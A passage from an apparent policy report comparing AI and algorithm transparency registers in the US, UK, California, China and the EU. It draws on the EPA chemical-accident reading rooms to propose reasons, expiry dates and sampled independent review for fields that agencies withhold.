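In the United States, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells other agencies to leave out AI that is part of a national security system, along with most basic and applied research. They must still list research systems that already control or significantly influence decisions about individuals.

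Agencies can also remove a use from the public inventory if the law protects the information, for example under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, they must cut those details and publish the rest. Under OMB's rules, an agency cannot withhold a use on the grounds that the public doesn't interact with it, or to avoid embarrassment or conceal inefficiency, mistakes or violations of the law.

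These are the motives critics of secrecy suspect, so it is useful to have them in writing. But an agency that wants to avoid embarrassment will give a different reason, and someone has to check whether it is genuine. OMB also lets agencies delete the identifier column from their public files, which makes systems harder to trace with no obvious security benefit.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts only 24 entries marked as withheld among the 3,611 in the 2025 release, 15 of them from NASA. This count understates how much agencies hide, because they can also leave a use out of the public file altogether. The Department of Justice said its inventory was incomplete because of restrictions on sharing information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, but AI Analytics shows no withheld entries for the department.

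Agencies can also withhold individual answers. When Das and colleagues compared the American inventories, they put responses such as "Redacted for cybersecurity purposes" in a separate category. They published no total for that category, but of the 548 uses for which agencies had to describe the data in both 2024 and 2025, at most 60 had a withheld answer in either year. That figure also includes answers such as "unknown" and "not applicable". For the question about personal information, at most one of 485 uses had a withheld answer.

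Official secrecy therefore explains little of what is missing from the published American entries, and blank answers are a bigger problem. An agency that leaves a field empty can blame a late form, whereas marking it as withheld invites questions about the agency's legal grounds. Rules against excessive secrecy will not achieve much if agencies can leave fields blank instead.

OMB has a better rule for waivers. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, such as testing before deployment, for a high-impact use if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. If the use is secret, the agency must still publish how many such uses have waivers and how many safeguards it has waived for each. Nobody could use those numbers to attack a system, but they would give a member of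 Congress grounds to ask why a secret system was running without the usual tests.

### British exemptions and Californian redactions

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard largely follows the exemptions in the country's Freedom of Information Act. Each department decides for itself which details to leave out, such as those that would harm national security or help people evade the police. But anyone can request the missing details under the Act and appeal to the Information Commissioner if the department refuses. For many exemptions, the department must show that the harm outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

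Britain therefore has an independent reviewer, but only people who know there is something to ask for can use it. People can ask about a visible gap in a published record, but if the department publishes no record, they may never learn that the tool exists.

California's SB 53 requires private developers of frontier models to publish safety documents. They can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of any redactions, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

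The duty to keep the unredacted original is useful because an investigator who later obtained it could see whether a developer had hidden a dangerous result or merely an embarrassing one. But developers can redact without prior approval, and they can limit their explanation by arguing that a fuller one would reveal the redacted information.

Requiring developers to label each redaction as commercial or safety-related would help, because a fixed delay before publication usually suits only the commercial ones.

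New York has since rewritten its RAISE Act to follow California's law more closely, and Illinois has adopted a framework inspired by it. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included a stronger check. State officials, including the attorney general, could have asked for a developer's safety protocol, and the developer could have redacted only what federal law required. Officials would have seen a fuller version than the public did, so they could have judged whether the public redactions were reasonable.

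### China's algorithm registry

Since March 2022, Chinese companies have had to file recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. Later rules extended the duty to services that generate text, images and other content.

The public can look up an algorithm's name, type, provider, product and filing number, and read a short description of how it works and what it is for. The company writes this description specifically for publication. The regulator also receives the company's assessment of the algorithm's security, which the public does not see.

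This arrangement resembles the confidential registry McKernon and colleagues proposed, but adds a public summary. It shows that a government can collect a detailed file and still tell people roughly what an algorithm does. But China's registry covers companies' internet services, so it reveals little about the systems the Chinese state uses on its own citizens.

Das and colleagues cite a comparison of the Chinese and British registers, which found that registers can serve purposes ranging from public disclosure to approval before launch. China's filing rules are also part of the government's control over online speech. A regulator with a confidential file might notice that an algorithm harms its users, but it might be more interested in whether the algorithm spreads criticism of the government. The public can't tell from the short descriptions which of these the regulator has checked.

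### Chemical accidents in a reading room

In 1999 the United States had to decide how to handle information about possible chemical accidents that was vital to some readers and potentially useful to terrorists. Plants that stored large amounts of dangerous chemicals had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a plan that included a worst-case accident, with estimates of how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people lived within that distance.

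The EPA had planned to put the scenarios online. Security officials and the chemical industry warned that terrorists could use a searchable national database to find the plants where an attack would kill the most people. Bostrom would call this risk an attention hazard. Supporters of publication replied that residents needed the scenarios to prepare for accidents and to press companies to use safer chemicals.

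In August 1999 Congress exempted the scenarios from freedom of information requests for one year. It told the government to assess the security risk and the benefits of disclosure, and then to write a permanent rule. If officials missed the deadline, the exemption would expire. They published the rule on 4 August 2000, with one day left.

The rule required at least 50 reading rooms across the country. Visitors who show identification and sign in can read the scenarios on paper and take notes, but cannot photocopy them. Each visitor can see the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, located anywhere in the country, plus those for any plant that could affect the area where the visitor lives or works. A separate service tells people whether an accident might reach a particular address.

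These limits mainly affect people who want the whole list. About 15,000 plants filed plans at first, so a visitor reading about ten a month would have needed 125 years to see them all. A resident can read everything about the plants near her home if she can get to a reading room, but getting there is a serious obstacle for someone who lives hours away or can't take time off work. The limits also stop honest researchers from comparing plants across the country.

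The rule still restricts access to the scenarios, but access to the less sensitive parts of the plans has changed several times. The EPA took those parts off its website after the September 2001 attacks. In 2023 the Data Liberation Project, which obtains and publishes government datasets, released a copy it had received through a freedom of information request. The EPA opened its own search tool in 2024, then removed it in April 2025. A law that specifies what officials may hide should therefore also specify what they must publish, because otherwise they can end up withholding the rest of the record too.

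A reading room would suit AI information that is dangerous mainly in bulk, such as a list of every council using a particular version of a model. A claimant could read about her own council without getting a list of targets. But a visitor could learn a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards in a single reading, so a reading room would not be suitable for that kind of information.

### Whether the right systems are hidden

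Police and border agencies have a reasonable case for some secrecy. A smuggler who knows which travel patterns a system flags can choose a different route, and the agency usually knows best which details would help him. But secrecy may leave people who face arrest or deportation the least able to find out about a system, even though they have the strongest reason to challenge it.

The American inventories differ from the EU's approach by publicly describing law enforcement systems. AI Analytics counts 285 such systems in the 2025 release, including 130 that agencies classified as high-impact. Among those described are facial matching at airports and a model that assesses travellers. In the EU, police and border agencies will register comparable high-risk systems in the hidden section, where the public cannot learn even their names.

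The Department of Homeland Security evidently thought it could reveal the existence and purpose of many sensitive systems. It could have withheld an entry if it had legal grounds, but AI Analytics found none marked as withheld among the department's 238. The department may have left other systems out completely. No one has measured whether the American entries helped anybody evade the police or border checks, so they don't prove that publication is safe.

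Lawmakers should therefore decide separately whether each field in a register entry can be hidden. A border agency may need to hide the signs that its software looks for, but it will rarely need to hide that it uses software to assess travellers, or how to complain about the result. Undercover work is a possible exception, because even a tool's name might reveal an investigation.

Agencies use secrecy to protect themselves as well as the public. The Dutch tax authority misled its regulator about its use of nationality data, and Spain's government first claimed that even BOSCO's specification was too dangerous to release. These cases are good reasons to check an agency's claim that disclosure would be dangerous, but not to assume that it is false, because criminals could exploit a fact that also embarrasses the agency.

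### Reasons, expiry dates and reviewers

The simplest remedy is to require a reason for each hidden field. Readers would then know that the information exists and why they can't see it. But agencies may copy and paste their reasons. In the 2025 American inventory, agencies wrote 109 justifications for not treating uses as high-impact when OMB presumed they were. Das and colleagues found only 69 different texts among them. Those justifications concerned risk labels, but agencies would probably write the same kind of boilerplate to justify hiding a field.

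A more specific question would make copying harder. The form could ask who might misuse the information, how, and why a less detailed version would still be dangerous. The agency could send its full answer to a reviewer and publish a shorter one that does not reveal the secret. Spain's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to BOSCO when it gave little weight to a security argument that would have applied to all source code.

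A hidden field normally stays hidden until someone challenges it, but an expiry date forces the agency to publish the field or make a fresh case for secrecy. The deadline in the chemical plant law seems to have pushed officials to act, since they finished their rule with a day to spare. But a deadline doesn't guarantee disclosure, as their rule made most of the restrictions permanent.

How long information stays hidden should depend on why it is hidden. For dangerous biological information, the end of that period should trigger a review rather than automatic publication. An expert might then decide to keep it hidden for another five years.

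Reasons and deadlines don't help much if the agency reviews its own decisions to withhold information. OMB reviews what agencies submit, but it is part of the White House and has its own interest in how the government looks. American courts are more independent. A judge in a freedom of information case can examine the withheld material in private, and the agency has to justify withholding it. But someone has to sue first, and lawsuits are slow and expensive.

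An independent reviewer could detect unjustified secrecy by checking a random sample of the hidden fields. Suppose, hypothetically, that a ministry hides 400 fields and has no good reason to hide 40 of them. If the reviewer checked 30 at random, she would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of those 40. She could then examine the rest more closely and publish how many fields she had checked and how many the ministry had to release. The public would learn how often the ministry hid fields without good reason, and the rightly hidden fields would stay hidden.

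The reviewer would also need to look for systems the ministry had never registered, since a sample of hidden fields can't reveal a missing entry. She could start with procurement records and budget requests. She would need technical advice too, or she might accept every security claim because she couldn't tell which were exaggerated.

The EU already has most of what it needs to try this. The authorities that can open the hidden section could sample its entries and publish the results. Under the amended Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents from market surveillance authorities when they need them for their work. Those authorities must get the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body could use this power to examine a border agency's rights assessment of an AI system, but it would first have to know the system existed. The Commission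 could make that easier by publishing the number of hidden entries for each country and area of use.
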